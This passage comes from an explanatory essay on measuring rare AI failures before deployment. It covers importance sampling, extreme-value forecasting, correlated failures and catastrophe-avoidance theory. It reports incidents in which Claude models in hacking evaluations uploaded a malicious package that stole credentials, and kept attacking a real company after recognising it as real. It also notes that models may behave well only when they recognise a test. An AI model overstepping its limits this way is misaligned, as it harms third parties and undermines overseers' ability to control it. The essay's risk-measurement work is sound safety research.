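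These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower, but even a low rate produces failures at this scale. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would miss the problem 99% of the time, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would include about a hundred such prompts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that alignment training often makes bad outputs improbable instead of removing them, so tests can miss outputs that still occur in deployment.

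Models are usually tested on each question once, but a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

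Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a less safe copy, sample its answers, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer a fifth of the time, and each such answer is 2,000 times less likely under the original. Among 500 answers, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000, which is so low that 500 answers from the original model would most likely include no failures.

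The method works well at that scale, matching the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But one in 10,000 is still far more common than one in 100 billion. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so measuring one version of a question reveals little about the others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that the estimate can collapse if the altered copy rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts the effort towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in a failure.

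### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. This probability is useful even when the model behaves well throughout the test, because a query with a probability of one in 1,000 is more likely to cause a failure than one with a probability of one in a billion.

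They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, the top of this plot should often be close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

In practice, the logarithm of the riskiest query's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 queries and about one in 2,400 for 100,000.

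Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution.

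The largest deployments in these experiments were 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to 10¹¹ extends the line by a factor of 100 million. In the example above, the riskiest query has a one-in-four chance of causing a failure, according to the extended line. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at such scales, but they couldn't check because that would take millions to billions of queries. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so their experiments left out the changes in users' requests that make the low-stakes argument necessary.

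Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail even over much shorter extrapolations. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

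Part of the explanation is that a deployment can contain a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the rare ones lie far above it. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can fix this if the model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose instead training the model until forecasts from small samples become accurate. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did.

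To make its pre-release test resemble deployment, OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten.

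Simulated conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. This matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 500,000 times in 10¹¹ responses. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations. To find such rare faults, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other tests designed to provoke failures.

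Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can make rough estimates from public data. In a companion study, OpenAI found that 95% of the rates predicted from the public dataset WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones.

### Why copies of one version fail together

All copies of a version share the same weights, so their failures tend to cluster. If a misleading web page gets one copy to delete a user's files, it can probably get any other copy that reads it to do the same.

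Suppose two hypothetical versions each make 10¹¹ decisions. The first fails on one decision in a million, at random, and so produces about 100,000 failures. The second has a 1% chance of containing a defect that makes it fail once in 10,000 decisions, and without the defect it never fails. Its expected number of failures is also 100,000, but the actual number will be either zero or about 10 million.

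If the second version's defect exists, 10,000 representative tests have a 63% chance of revealing it, but only a 1% chance of revealing a failure in the first version. The tests can reveal the defect only if they include whatever triggers it. If the trigger is the installation guide for a software package that doesn't exist until two months after the model's release, no amount of testing before release would find the defect. If the agent then makes 600 million tool calls a day, and one in 10,000 follows the guide and damages something, it makes 60,000 harmful calls a day. Even if the defect is corrected in only three days, the total is 180,000.

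Clustering also weakens what a developer can conclude from clean tests, because the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 variations on each of 100 scenarios, and the model passes either all or none of the variations on each scenario, the developer has in effect run 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, or 3 billion failures in 10¹¹ decisions.

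### When a single catastrophe is too many

Regret adds up losses, so enough good decisions can offset a large loss. That makes little sense for irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as a disaster for society.

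If every decision carries a risk of 10⁻¹¹ and the version makes 10¹¹ decisions, the chance of no catastrophe is:

(1 − 10⁻¹¹)^(10¹¹) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

If each decision had a risk of about 10⁻¹¹ of doing lasting harm, the chance that none would do so is about 90% over 10¹⁰ decisions and about 0.005% over 10¹². A 99% chance over 10¹¹ decisions would require a risk of about 10⁻¹³ per decision.

A learning method can have very low average regret and still fail this test. If total regret grows as the square root of the number of decisions, T, then 10¹² decisions produce about a million units of regret, or one millionth of a unit per decision. If each unit is one expected catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as T grows.

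The rounds don't have to be independent, because each chance is conditional on no catastrophe so far, but clustering changes the result. Suppose a version has a 1% chance of a defect that creates a risk of 10⁻⁹ per decision, and no risk otherwise. The average risk per decision is still 10⁻¹¹, but the chance of no catastrophe in 10¹¹ decisions is now 99% instead of 37%, because only a version with the defect can cause one, and it is almost certain to do so before it is replaced. If the first billion decisions pass safely, the probability of the defect falls from 1% to about 0.4%, so each later decision is safer than it first appeared.

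Retraining alone can't solve this problem, because the model would have to cause a catastrophe to get the feedback that teaches it to avoid one. Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They first prove that this isn't enough without further assumptions. In the worst case, the learner must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

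The positive result depends on two assumptions. The first, called local generalization, is that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The second is that the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. The learner can then become almost as safe as the mentor, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The number of questions can still be enormous. If, for illustration, it grew as T to the power 0.9, where T is the number of decisions, a version that made 10¹¹ decisions would ask about 8 billion times. The learner is also only as safe as its mentor, and a mentor with a 10⁻¹¹ risk of causing lasting harm per decision would have a 37% chance of making 10¹¹ decisions without causing any.

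Local generalization is a strong assumption for language models. Angell and colleagues' finding about rewording suggests that situations a person would consider similar may carry very different risks when the model handles them. The theory allows definitions of similarity based on features other than wording, but someone would still have to show that suitable features exist.

### Test runs that reached real systems

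Some incidents in 2026 showed how much a single run can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into another machine. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

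In one run, Mythos 5 found instructions that told employees of a fictional company to install a software package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, where the code stole the company's credentials before the package was removed. Mythos 5 used those credentials to get further into the company's systems.

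The harm from uploading that package depended on who would install it, which Mythos 5 could not have known. An estimate of ρ based only on the upload of one file to a registry would have missed most of the damage.

Another incident shows how copies of one version can fail in the same way. In four runs of the same test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name. In each run, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. Across these runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

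The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Retraining couldn't have corrected the behaviour during those months because nobody knew about it.

All these cases came from tests in which the models had instructions to attack and ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. It found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, but that proportion isn't a rate for ordinary use, since customers rarely ask a model to break into a network. Two companies' disclosures in nine days also don't establish an industry pattern, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler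 cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

### Lowering the stakes of each action

A defender of the low-stakes argument can reply that ρ isn't fixed. Developers and users can lower it by restricting what an agent may do, requiring approval for dangerous actions and letting the agent work where mistakes are easy to undo.

In the example at the start of this section, the stakes averaged 81 cents per call, more than the 44 cents that a $10 billion loss allowed for the coding agent's model. If approval removed 95% of the stakes from the irreversible calls, the total would fall from $810 million to $50 million, or 5 cents per call. The agent would then easily pass this looser test, though this assumes that no call can do more than $100 of harm.

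Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would also take little of people's time. If 0.8% of 600 million daily tool calls are irreversible, that makes 4.8 million approval requests a day. With the 15 million weekly users assumed in the middle estimate for Codex, each user would get about one request every three days. Requiring approval for every call would mean 40 requests per user per day.

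Irreversible actions are hard to recognise before they happen. A filter that missed 5% of them would let 240,000 through each day. If it also flagged 1% of the reversible calls, users would get about 6 million unnecessary approval requests a day, more than the necessary ones, and might turn approvals off, as experienced Claude Code users often do. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. That may work for a long coding job, but it is too late to intervene once an email has been sent.

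Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved, though it considers its figures for human involvement too high. If irreversible calls were spread evenly across all tool calls, 1.6 million of the 8 million irreversible calls in every billion would come from agents without a visible safeguard. The real number may be lower, because people presumably take more care with agents that can move money or delete data. But more calls may be unprotected if some of the visible safeguards don't work.

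In a reversible environment, nobody has to predict which actions are dangerous. An agent can edit a copy of a database, leave its emails as drafts, or move files to a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days. A mistaken deletion then means the work of restoring a file rather than the loss of it. But if nobody notices the deletion within 30 days, the file is gone. Reversibility also doesn't help once information has reached another person.

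All of these measures can fail. Anthropic's tests were supposed to run without internet access, which would have kept the attacks away from real companies, but a misconfiguration removed that protection without the testers knowing. Like a fault in the weights, a mistake in shared infrastructure can affect every agent that relies on it, and can make millions of decisions riskier without any change to the model.
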